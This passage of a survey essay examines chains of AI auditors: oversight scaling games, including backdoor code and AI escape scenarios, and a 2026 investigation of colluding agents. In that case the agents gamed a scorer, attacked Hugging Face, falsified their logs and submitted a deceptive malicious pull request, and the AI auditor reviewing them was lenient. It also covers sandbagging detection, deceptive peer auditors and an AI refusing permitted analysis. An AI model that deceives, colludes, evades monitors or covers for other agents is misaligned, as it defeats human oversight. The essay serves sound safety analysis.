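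Recursive reward modelling, another 2018 proposal, applies the same idea to grading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as using AI to help people evaluate AI. Neither method alone reveals whether the trained model is deceptive, since a deceptive model can also give the right answers in training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore considers adding a step to amplification in which a person inspects the model each time it changes, with the model's own help. This works for honest errors, but a deceptive model could use its part in the inspection to hide its deception.

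### Guards and Houdinis

How well a chain works depends on how often its links fail. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is a trusted auditor, and a Houdini, which is usually more capable and tries to evade the Guard. The researchers had 14 language models play both roles against one another, and gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

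1 / (1 + 10ˣ), where *x* = (*H* − *G*)/400.

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 9.1% of the time when it is 400 points behind, and 90.9% of the time when it is 400 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues measured general capability using the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They compared these ratings with the models' ratings for each game, expecting a line with three parts. Below some level of general capability, a model cannot play the game at all, and its game rating stays flat. Above that level, the game rating rises in a straight line until the model plays perfectly, then becomes flat again.

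Engels and colleagues checked this on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who goes first and says 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose, so more intelligence doesn't help a model that has discovered this strategy. The models' ratings roughly followed the expected line. For a chain of auditors, the important part is the middle of the line, especially whether the Guard's is steeper than the Houdini's. This differed among the four games they designed to resemble oversight.

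| Game | The Guard's task | Guard's skill as general capability rises | Houdini's skill as general capability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one killer among them | Rises faster than the Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Stays about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Barely rises | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
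| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a company in a simulated story | Rises | Stays about the same | 9.4% |

In the last column, the final Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's. On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point lead means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. Even with the number of intermediate systems that gave the best result in each game, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would usually fail in three of the four games.

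Debate's success rate of 51.7% is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Wargames has the lowest success rate, even though the Guard gains more than the Houdini from general capability. The success rate also depends on where each side starts, and the Guards presumably started from behind.

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini had to change a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong result on one input the Houdini had chosen. The Houdinis' skill rose steeply because more capable models were better at producing back doors that worked. Their working back doors were no more likely to fool the Guard than those from weaker models, so the slope might flatten once nearly every attempt works.

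### How many steps to take

To see how a chain's success depends on the number of steps, suppose that each point of general capability adds exactly one point to a model's rating in either role. Let *D* be the gap in general capability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and *n* the number of equal steps. Let *a* be the Guard's built-in advantage, meaning how far its rating would be above that of an equally capable Houdini. At every step, the Houdini's rating is then *D*/*n* − *a* points above the Guard's. The chain works only if all the steps do, so its chance of success is

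1 / (1 + 10ˣ)ⁿ, where *x* = (*D*/*n* − *a*)/400.

The following figures are for a gap of 400 points.

| Steps | Each step, no advantage | Whole chain, no advantage | Each step, 400-point advantage | Whole chain, 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 3.2% | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 1.7% | 84.9% | 52.0% |
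| 10 | 44.3% | 0.03% | 88.8% | 30.6% |

If the Guard has no rating advantage over an equally capable Houdini, it is best to cross the whole gap in one step, and even that usually fails. With a 400-point advantage, two steps are best. Adding steps makes each one easier, but never easier than auditing a system of equal capability. Even with the 400-point advantage, a Guard loses to an equally capable Houdini 9.1% of the time, so a chain with very many tiny steps will almost certainly fail somewhere. A chain therefore still needs auditors that are extremely reliable against their near-equals, because they have to succeed many times in a row. For a ten-step chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed 99.5% of the time, which requires the Guard's rating to be more than 900 points above the Houdini's at every step.

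Adding steps helps more when the gap is larger. If the gap is 1,600 points and the Guard still has a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds once in a thousand attempts, while the best chain, which has eight steps, succeeds 11.1% of the time. That is about a hundred times better, but the chain still fails eight times out of nine, which is too often to trust it with a superintelligence.

Developers might also have to repeat the procedure for each new system. Engels and colleagues express the cumulative risk of failure as a half-life. If each repetition has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all have succeeded drops below half at the fourteenth.

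### What the estimates leave out

The success rates in the four games are rough extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so any two were less than 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond this range and assumed that neither side's skill would level off.

The games were also role-play in which the researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, and a model following such an instruction may be much worse at deception than one with its own reason to deceive. In Wargames, both sides sent their plans to a third model, the narrator, which wrote the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the games, the AI was trying to manipulate the same fictional scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma. The outcomes of these stories might not predict whether an escape plan would work on a real company or whether a Guard would stop it.

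The estimates are too pessimistic in another respect, because they assume that every Houdini is trying to evade oversight. Real systems might mostly be honest. If only one system in ten tried to deceive and the rest needed no oversight, a chain with a 400-point advantage across a 400-point gap would succeed about 95% of the time with one or two steps, and 94% with four. The number of steps would matter far less than how often training produces a deceptive system.

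Multiplying the steps' success rates together also assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues tested single steps, and acknowledge that dependence between them could make errors either grow or shrink. The second rate in the product should be how often the second step succeeds *given that* the first one did. This will be higher than the average if success at the first step is a sign that the developers have found a training method that works, and lower if they trained the second system on the findings from the first audit, so that it learned what the auditor looks for.

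In the games, the Guard wins by catching the Houdini, but a chain needs the Houdini to become the next Guard. Developers would not give that role to a system that had just tried to plant a back door, so they would have to train a new one and test again.

Suppose they repeat this until a system passes, and the Guard catches 76% of deceptive systems, as in the two-step chain, and raises no false alarms. If half of all training runs produce a deceptive system, 19% of the systems that pass will be deceptive. If 90% of runs do, the share rises to 68%. The same Guard can therefore be quite useful or nearly useless, depending on how often training produces deceptive systems. The figures get worse if each new run learns from the last test. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) modelled populations of AI systems that pass on traits and face repeated alignment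 tests. Most of the simulated testing strategies ended with deceptive models that scored highly. Only a combination of measures improved every outcome the researchers tracked.

It is also doubtful that skill at oversight rises in a straight line with general capability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors that needed to notice when a value was of the wrong kind for the field requesting it. On average, they fell 39.1 percentage points short of the best possible result. The more capable models did not do detectably better, although with only nine models the study could have detected only a large effect. A 20-line program achieved the best possible result, and the models recognised almost every mismatch once the researchers told them what to compare. For a task like this, adding a sentence to the auditor's instructions may help more than replacing the auditor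 with a more capable one.

### Faults that pass to every successor

Engels and colleagues assume that people can trust the first Guard. If there is a 10% chance that it is deceptive, every success rate in the table for whole chains falls by a tenth. Their formula also gives a failure at the first step the same weight as a failure at the last, although in practice an early failure could do far more harm. If only the last system is deceptive, the earlier honest systems can help people investigate it. But a deceptive first system can help train the second and then report that the second is safe, leaving no honest system higher in the chain. The reports people receive might look the same as those from a chain that worked.

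*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a misalignment cycle in which AI agents that do most of a company's research could influence training so that their successors share their goals or contain a back door. Each successor would be more capable than the last. The cycle resembles Thompson's compiler, which put the same back door into every new version of itself.

A fault can also pass from one system to the next without any intention to deceive. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system in which one agent writes programs and a second agent revises both the first agent and its own method of revising. The researchers gave the system a benchmark in which some tasks used website security certificates that no recognised authority had issued. To pass these tasks, the second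 agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check, which protects users from impostor websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure programs for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

A clean benchmark removes a bad habit only if the habit lowers the score, and skipping a security check rarely makes a program fail an ordinary test. This fault was at least an instruction that people could read and delete. If it had been a tendency in a neural network's weights, they might have noticed only its effects. Pu and colleagues add that when a system changes its own method of improvement, earlier evidence about its safety may no longer apply, so auditors have to repeat their checks. This applies at every step in a chain of auditors, because each new auditor is a new part of the method.

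The most dangerous case is a system that behaves well at every task until it has to create its successor. That task offers more lasting influence than any other, and a good record on ordinary work is weak evidence of how the system will handle it. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* considers an AI system that plans to carry out six-month tasks safely but defect once it is asked to create its successor, and suggests that developers might be able to detect the thought. Detection is more plausible with a system about as capable as a person than with one several steps further up the chain, which is a good reason to put most of the effort into the first link.

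In Bowkis and colleagues' outline of automated alignment research, Agent N and human researchers work out how to make Agent N+1 safe and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. People do less of the work with each generation. The plan explicitly requires that Agent 0 is not scheming. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) objects that if people hand over alignment research completely, building the last automated researcher is the last alignment work they do. From then on, the combined system is either aligned or not, and relying on it is a "Hail Mary". The objection is weaker if people stay involved and can still stop or reverse the process, but this would limit how quickly the chain could produce stronger systems.

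### Whether small flaws shrink or grow

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that a chain can start with an imperfect system, as long as that system wants its successors to be better than itself and is able to make them so. A system like this would notice some of its own flaws and remove them from the next generation. The essay calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference".

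Two chains that start with equally good systems can end up with very different levels of flaws, depending on whether inherited flaws become more or less serious with each generation. Suppose that each generation adds one new flaw, with a seriousness of 1, and that the flaws it inherits are *r* times as serious as they were in its predecessor. If *r* is 0.5, the total seriousness never rises above 2, however long the chain. If *r* is 1.2, because flawed systems are worse at finding flaws, the total reaches about 26 after ten generations and keeps growing.

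Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to enter. It estimates that a chain with a good start and about a month's lead over competitors has a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. It also advises handing over to systems no more capable than the best human experts, since more capable ones are harder to check and more likely to scheme. But these estimates leave out scheming, which it treats as a separate problem. A scheming system would try to pass its hidden goal on to its successors, so *r* would be at least 1 for this flaw. The system might even repair every other flaw, which would make the chain look healthier.

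*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides some evidence that AI can already repair known flaws in another model. AI systems acting as researchers post-trained other models to reduce particular kinds of misbehaviour. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so a system could try hundreds of ideas and score them on a fixed benchmark. Human suggestions about which direction to explore did not improve the results. But the method requires a benchmark for the flaw, and none exists for flaws that first appear in a more capable model or that were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. The paper warns that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, and that a system seeking high scores could tamper with the scoring. In either case, *r* could rise as the chain gets longer.

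Slow changes are easy to miss if each auditor compares a new system only with the one before. Suppose each auditor accepts any system that answers at most 2% of ethical questions differently from its predecessor. After 20 generations, up to 40% of the answers could have changed without a rejection. *SAHOO* (2026), a set of safeguards for models that improve themselves, avoids this by comparing each version with the first. The auditor then has to distinguish corruption from progress, since people would want a wiser system to change some of its answers.

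Bostrom suggested a similar precaution for the panel. Its original, unenhanced members could keep reviewing the others through many rounds of enhancement, so that a flaw too subtle to notice at first would have more time to become apparent. This brings back the capability gap that the small steps were meant to close, since after ten rounds the original members are ten steps below the minds they review. Another problem is that they could try out their tests only on minds that already existed. They could still compare records from every round and restore earlier versions, unless the more capable minds had found a way to stop them.

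## The 2026 Hugging Face investigation, where a model analysed agents of its own kind

Nobody has built a chain of auditors that reaches a superintelligence, but people have already had to rely on one AI model's account of what others did. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model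 and about 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and later reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own risks. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied the roughly $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of its models) that they used. It could also remove confidential material from their report.

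### Too much for people to read

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). If the average was two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and 65 working years to read them all. A model could read them all in under seven minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest speed OpenAI allowed the investigators.

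GPT-5.6 Sol agents therefore did most of the analysis, often by directing further Sol agents. A typical search for some kind of conduct went like this:

1. The investigators chose a question, such as whether any agent had tried to deceive people. They ended up with twelve.
2. Sol went through every transcript in pieces. For each piece it listed the entries that bore on the question, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
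3. Another Sol agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, looked up some of the context and wrote a report.
4. The investigators read the report and some of the passages it cited.

If Sol overlooked something at step 2 or left it out at step 3, the investigators were unlikely to learn of it. They also read some passages picked at random, but these were a tiny part of the whole.

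Sol was partly auditing itself, since 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest batch came from Sol agents. The rest came from the research model. OpenAI withheld details of that model's training from the report, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the two models are related, which affects how likely Sol is to share or excuse the research model's faults.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

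Some of the errors were plain mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. On the second visit, an agent searched the 285 transcripts then available to find who had written 15 messages about the attack, and identified three of the writers. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and identified six, so the agent had missed at least half of those it could have found.

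Sol also missed cases where the audited agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. An early search for deception did not detect this. A later search for tampering found it in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The falsified entries that people saw were all small, obvious tests, and subtler ones would have been harder for Sol to find.

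Sol could read the transcripts, but the investigators still had to read Sol's analysis. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. Checking a claim was slow because a message or a line of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators had no time to read and use much of what Sol had written on the last visit.

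Sol's tendency to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing was more worrying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious pull request, which is a proposed change to a program's code, to a private Hugging Face project. It described the change as temporary diagnostics. The Sol agent that reported this did not clearly say that the conduct was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to review the case, it said the report might have overstated the problem. It reasoned that the other agents on the message board had approved the attacker's actions and that, for all the attacker knew, the project's owner might have approved too. But approval from agents involved in the same attack does not excuse it.

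A reader who trusted the second opinion here would have moved further from the truth. The case also bears on one of the investigation's main findings, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Greenblatt (2026) reports this finding in a summary with the same title as the full report, and gives the pull request as a representative example of the most severe cases. But Sol did the searching, and if it described a case this severe too mildly, it may have passed over others altogether. Wijk and colleagues accept that their searches cannot rule out stronger examples.

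The investigators also write that they were "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive in their analysis." They had specific reasons for concern, because copies of Sol had cooperated with other agents in the activity under investigation, knowing it was unwanted. Reading about this cooperation might have prompted Sol to join in by protecting the agents. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have noticed any.

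The investigators defend using Sol by saying that the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. That is a good reason to use it, because nearly all the transcripts would otherwise have gone unread, but not a reason to believe everything it wrote. The investigators think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors.

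### Claims that came with evidence

Some of Sol's work was much easier to trust. To find out whether they had nearly all the relevant transcripts, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and asked an analysis agent to find who had written each one. It found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. A person can check such an answer by opening the transcript at the place the agent cites. That citation serves as a certificate, so trusting the answer hardly depends on Sol's honesty.

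The investigators also needed to know when each action had happened, which the transcripts did not record. Sol helped them estimate the times from occasions when an agent had seen a clock. OpenAI then looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes.

OpenAI cannot confirm that no agent did something by pointing to a passage in a transcript, and there is no correct answer against which it can check a description such as "innocuous". The investigation is therefore much better evidence that hundreds of agents took part in the attack than that hardly any of them wanted to deceive people.

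The request for more data may have been the most valuable check. The 285 transcripts turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity, and the investigators did not learn that agents had falsified records until OpenAI gave them the larger set. Without that request, even a far more intelligent auditor would have been missing the same evidence.

### Detection rates on labelled transcripts

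Nobody could calculate Sol's detection rate in the investigation, because nobody knew how much misconduct the transcripts contained. METR (2025) had earlier published 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks, with the misconduct labelled. Human reviewers checked every transcript that METR labelled as misconduct. The misconduct includes reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately does worse than it could. METR's best AI monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misconduct with a false alarm rate of 5%.

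The political scientists Andy Hall and Dan Thompson repeated the test in October 2026 because of the doubts about Sol. Their paper, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the false alarm rate again at 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson did not test Sol, so its rates remain unknown.

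The sandbagging figure probably overstates how well sandbagging can be detected. METR looked for natural cases and found no clear ones, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model delete the references to the instruction. METR warns that the resulting sandbagging is often obvious. In some cases the agent writes that it wants to look like a weaker model and then lists the mistakes it will make. An agent with its own reason to sandbag might not write this down.

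Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. Different instructions might have avoided the refusals but would have made the results harder to compare with METR's.

### False alarms at scale

A false alarm rate of 5% can produce many false alarms, because it applies to every innocent run and in most settings nearly all runs are innocent. The following figures are for a million runs and an auditor that detects 80% of misconduct.

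| Share of runs with misconduct | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 20 | 49,995 | 0.16% |

If one run in a thousand is bad and each alarm takes a person ten minutes to investigate, finding the 800 real cases takes more than four working years. Reviewers would see about 62 false alarms for every real one, and might well stop looking carefully. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts Hall and Thompson's own ratio at 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A 5% false-alarm rate gives about that ratio when 3% or 4% of runs are bad, which is a high rate of misconduct.

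People can make the auditor raise fewer alarms, but then it misses more incidents. Very large searches make this trade-off hard to avoid. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests. A 5% false alarm rate would have produced about 460,000 false alarms, so a search of this size needs a much stricter threshold. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and nothing else as serious. This is mildly reassuring, although an auditor that detects only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

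Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where people must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The reason is that known error rates can be subtracted out. If an auditor with detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f* flags a share *q* of all runs, the true share of bad runs is

(*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If an auditor with the rates in the table flags 12.5% of runs, we can infer that 10% are bad, even without knowing which flagged runs are innocent. This inference fails when misconduct is rare. If one run in a thousand is bad, the auditor flags 5.075% of runs, and a tiny error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the estimate by more than the true share of bad runs.

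In the Hugging Face investigation, labelling errors also mattered less for overall counts than for searches for rare behaviour. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack would still be roughly right if quite a few labels were wrong. But when Sol searched for agents that had considered warning a human, it returned ten cases, and people judged only three to six of them to be real. Finding a single agent that had set out to mislead the investigators would have been even harder.

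### Lack of skill or lack of trust

The missing data and the invented differences look like a lack of skill, because they did not obviously help the agents under review and the investigators got somewhat better results by changing their instructions to the model. Other models have also had difficulty with this kind of work. *How good are slop-vestigators?* (2026) gave twelve models the logs of another message board that OpenAI agents had used, this one on a German wiki. It scored their reports mainly by how many of 38 findings from a human investigation they contained. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 51.5%. Sol scored 29% when it had ten minutes and 48.6% when it had two hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%, partly because it chose the wrong findings to include. The models worked from a fixed set of logs, so the test did not measure whether they would notice missing data.

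Sol's leniency is harder to explain, because an auditor could write the same mild report whether it was too trusting or covering for the agent. One clue is that the investigators also suspected Sol of exaggerating how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which an auditor trying to protect them would have had little reason to do.

A better test is to hide the audited agent's reasoning from the auditor. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes a result from Anthropic's study of its own incidents, in which Claude had acted on real systems that it took to be simulated. An AI monitor that could read Claude's reasoning accepted that the systems were simulated and flagged about 1% of its actions. When the monitor saw only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A monitor that wanted to shield Claude could have done so in both conditions, so the difference suggests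 that the monitor was persuaded by Claude's reasoning.

Auditors should sometimes see an agent's reasoning. METR found that access to it was key to detecting sandbagging, which often leaves no sign in the agent's actions, but made little difference for detecting reward hacking. Investigators could run the auditor with and without the reasoning and read the cases where the verdicts differ.

*How good are slop-vestigators?* tested for loyalty with a second version of the logs, which replaced the names of OpenAI and GPT with those of Anthropic and Claude. A loyal OpenAI model should blame Anthropic more readily than its own maker. Sol scored 24% on tracing the agents to an AI company when that company was Anthropic and 15% when it was OpenAI, but the researchers found no statistically significant loyalty effect. OpenAI's models were much worse than others at this in both versions, which fits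 a general reluctance to accuse any company at least as well as it fits a cover-up. In the discussion below the post, the researchers put the chance of a cover-up at about 5%. The test would also fail if a model recognised its own kind by writing style, since only the names and network addresses had changed.

Investigators could also give the same transcripts to a model from another developer, but it might refuse to analyse them. Claude Fable 5.1 declined every request in the wiki test, and even Sol could do its work for Wijk and colleagues only after OpenAI had switched off the filters that restrict its use on hacking material. When a model refuses, the investigators at least know that the audit has not happened. Confidentiality is another obstacle. OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and would probably not have sent all of it to a competitor.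 An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would avoid this problem, though it might be less skilled.

None of these comparisons would expose an auditor that is honest about almost everything but lies about a few important cases. To catch one, investigators could mix transcripts containing known misconduct in with the real ones. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar method, planting hidden behaviours in the models on which it trains auditors. Investigators could also read a few random transcripts in full and compare their notes with Sol's. At 100 hours each, ten transcripts would take one person about half a year. If Sol's account held up in all ten, the investigators could be 95% confident that it was misleading for no more than about a quarter of the transcripts.

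## Superintelligent systems that verify one another

After the Hugging Face attack, the investigators could open a transcript and judge whether Sol had described it fairly. People may not be able to do this with a superintelligence's reasoning. One response is to have several superintelligent systems check one another, with no people involved in the checking. Each system is both a delegate and a peer auditor, and people don't have to trust any one of them.

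### The multi-box protocol

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, starts with several superintelligent systems that differ greatly from one another. Each is in a "box" that cuts it off from people and from the other systems. They need not be aligned (roughly, disposed to act as people want) at the start, because they can modify themselves until they are. Their only outlet is a shared record of submissions. For one system, the process goes like this:

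1. The system asks to change its own software or hardware. The others vote on the request, mainly on whether the change would make the system more able or more willing to escape.
2. Once the system considers itself aligned, it submits a proof of this in ordinary language. Monitors outside the box attach a snapshot of its current hardware and software, which the system cannot edit.
3. Each of the other systems either validates the proof or points out a flaw. They can all read the proof, but not one another's verdicts.
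4. Systems gain reputation for correct verdicts and lose it for incorrect ones.
5. The system leaves its box if several systems with high reputations have validated its proof and its own reputation is also high.

Negozio assumes that the systems want to leave, which gives them a reason to build a good reputation. The protocol tries to stop them from hiding messages in their submissions by giving a very large reputation reward for reporting one and terminating the sender.

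The protocol uses a "consistent group" of systems to decide which verdicts in step 4 are correct. This is the largest set of systems in which every pair agrees on at least a certain share of verdicts, and the majority's verdict counts as correct. Negozio doesn't want people to decide, because they may not understand the proofs and a clever false proof might fool them.

Negozio argues that the group can be trusted because separated systems can keep agreeing over many questions only if they are reporting the truth. The argument comes from a story about students who say that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. Their professor puts them in separate rooms and asks which tyre it was. Students who are telling the truth will give the same answer, while liars who did not foresee the question probably won't.

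An appendix turns this into a theorem. Honest systems sometimes make mistakes, but independently of one another. If two of them give the wrong verdict with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, both below one half, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) + ε₁ε₂.

Two honest systems that each err 10% of the time therefore agree on 82% of verdicts. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees on only 50%. The difference becomes clearer over many verdicts. If at least two of ten systems are honest, the theorem implies that 500 verdicts and a 70% agreement threshold give a more than 99.5% chance that the consistent group contains all the honest systems and no others.

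### Whether agreement is a sign of truth

The theorem depends almost entirely on the 50% figure, which assumes that a deceptive system agrees with a perfectly accurate one half the time, whatever the question. Such a system is in effect answering at random. A system that wanted to mislead people would lie where it helped and tell the truth elsewhere. If it erred as often as the honest systems do, but also reversed its verdict in one case out of 100, it would agree with each honest system on 81.4% of verdicts, compared with 82% between honest systems. It would easily qualify for the consistent group, even if the reversed verdicts included every one on whether to release a dangerous system.

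The comparison with the students is also misleading, because a car has four tyres but a verdict on a proof has only two possible values. Two students who each pick a tyre at random agree a quarter of the time, whereas two systems that both give the wrong verdict on a proof always agree. The systems can do this without a plan if they have a reason to lie about the same proofs, and they may have one, since they all want to leave their boxes. Each might decide on its own to validate every proof of alignment, hoping that the others will do the same.

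Reputation would then reward the wrong systems. Suppose that six of the ten systems validate everything, the other four are honest, and only verdicts on proofs count. If half of the proofs are sound, the six always agree with one another but agree with each honest system only half the time, so they become the consistent group. The honest systems lose reputation whenever they reject a bad proof. If nine out of ten proofs are sound, all ten systems pass the 70% threshold, but the six outvote the four. In both cases, reputation measures agreement with the majority, so it is a good measure of accuracy only if the majority is already accurate.

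People could score the systems on questions that humans can settle themselves, such as theorems with Lean certificates. A system's reputation would then depend on more than the other systems' judgments. However, a system could be honest about theorems and still lie about whether another system is aligned.

Negozio considers whether the systems might adopt a convenient false meaning of "aligned". It replies that separated systems could not all settle on the same false meaning, because there are infinitely many false meanings and only one true one, which ordinary human usage fixes. It also relies on a conjecture that the opinions of intelligent agents converge on the truth as their intelligence grows without limit. This is plausible for facts, including what people mean by a word. But a system can know what people mean and report something else, so convergent beliefs would not guarantee honest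 reports. Separated systems might also reach the same false meaning. If their developers all trained them on human approval, they might all take "aligned" to mean "likely to win approval".

Honest systems can also make the same mistakes, as the Go programs did about rings. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reported that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend among more than 350 models, even between models from different developers. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong had picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for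 example whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes were worth about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent judges. Better ways of combining the votes barely helped. The correct answer in this test was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and the correlation persisted in the vendors' higher-tier versions. If superintelligent systems follow this pattern, a unanimous panel of peer auditors could be much less reliable than its size suggests.

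An optional safeguard in the protocol is more convincing than the consistent group. People run several separate processes with different systems, and release no candidate until every process has produced one. Each candidate then examines the others' proofs and full records, and all must approve the release. A single honest candidate can block it, and people don't need to know which one is honest. If each of five candidates independently has a 50% chance of being deceptive, all five are deceptive only about 3% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that something they share, such as training data, has made them all deceptive, the chance that all are deceptive stays above 20% however many processes people run.

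One deceptive candidate could also block all the honest ones, which would be safe but leave people with nothing to use. Negozio acknowledges that more boxes also mean more chances of an escape. If each of 20 boxes independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%.

### The supervisory tower

Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding more auditors, however intelligent, cannot solve the problem. The argument concerns a "supervisory tower", a sequence of systems M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. M₀ is the general AI system that people want to control, and each later system must verify a safety property of the one just below it.

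Suppose first that M₁ is weaker than M₀. Gumbau Mezquita takes this to mean that M₁ can examine M₀'s behaviour only on a fixed, limited set of inputs, say a million. Then there is a modified version of M₀ that behaves the same on those million inputs but dangerously on some other input. M₁ has to give both versions the same verdict.

To avoid this blind spot, M₁ would have to be able to represent everything M₀ might do. M₀ is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that M₁ must also be Turing-complete, and therefore a general AI system itself.

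M₁ then needs its own supervisor, M₂. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to systems that rewrite themselves, to show that no algorithm can decide for all of them whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. M₂ therefore has no general way to certify that M₁ will keep supervising properly, and M₃ has the same difficulty with M₂. If the tower of supervisors is finite, the top one is always uncertified, and if it is infinite, it never reaches a certified one.

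### From no universal verifier to no useful audit

The theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right verdict on every possible system before every possible change, but auditing one particular delegate requires much less.

An auditor can read a program to learn how it handles inputs the auditor has never tried. Suppose the last step of a heating controller replaces any setting above 25 degrees with 25, and nothing else in the program can bypass that step. A short proof then shows that the controller never outputs a setting above 25 degrees. An auditor far weaker than the system that wrote the program can check such a proof and so confirm this property for every input. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this approach would stop the system from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex, but any fixed verifier has this limitation, and it doesn't let dangerous actions through.

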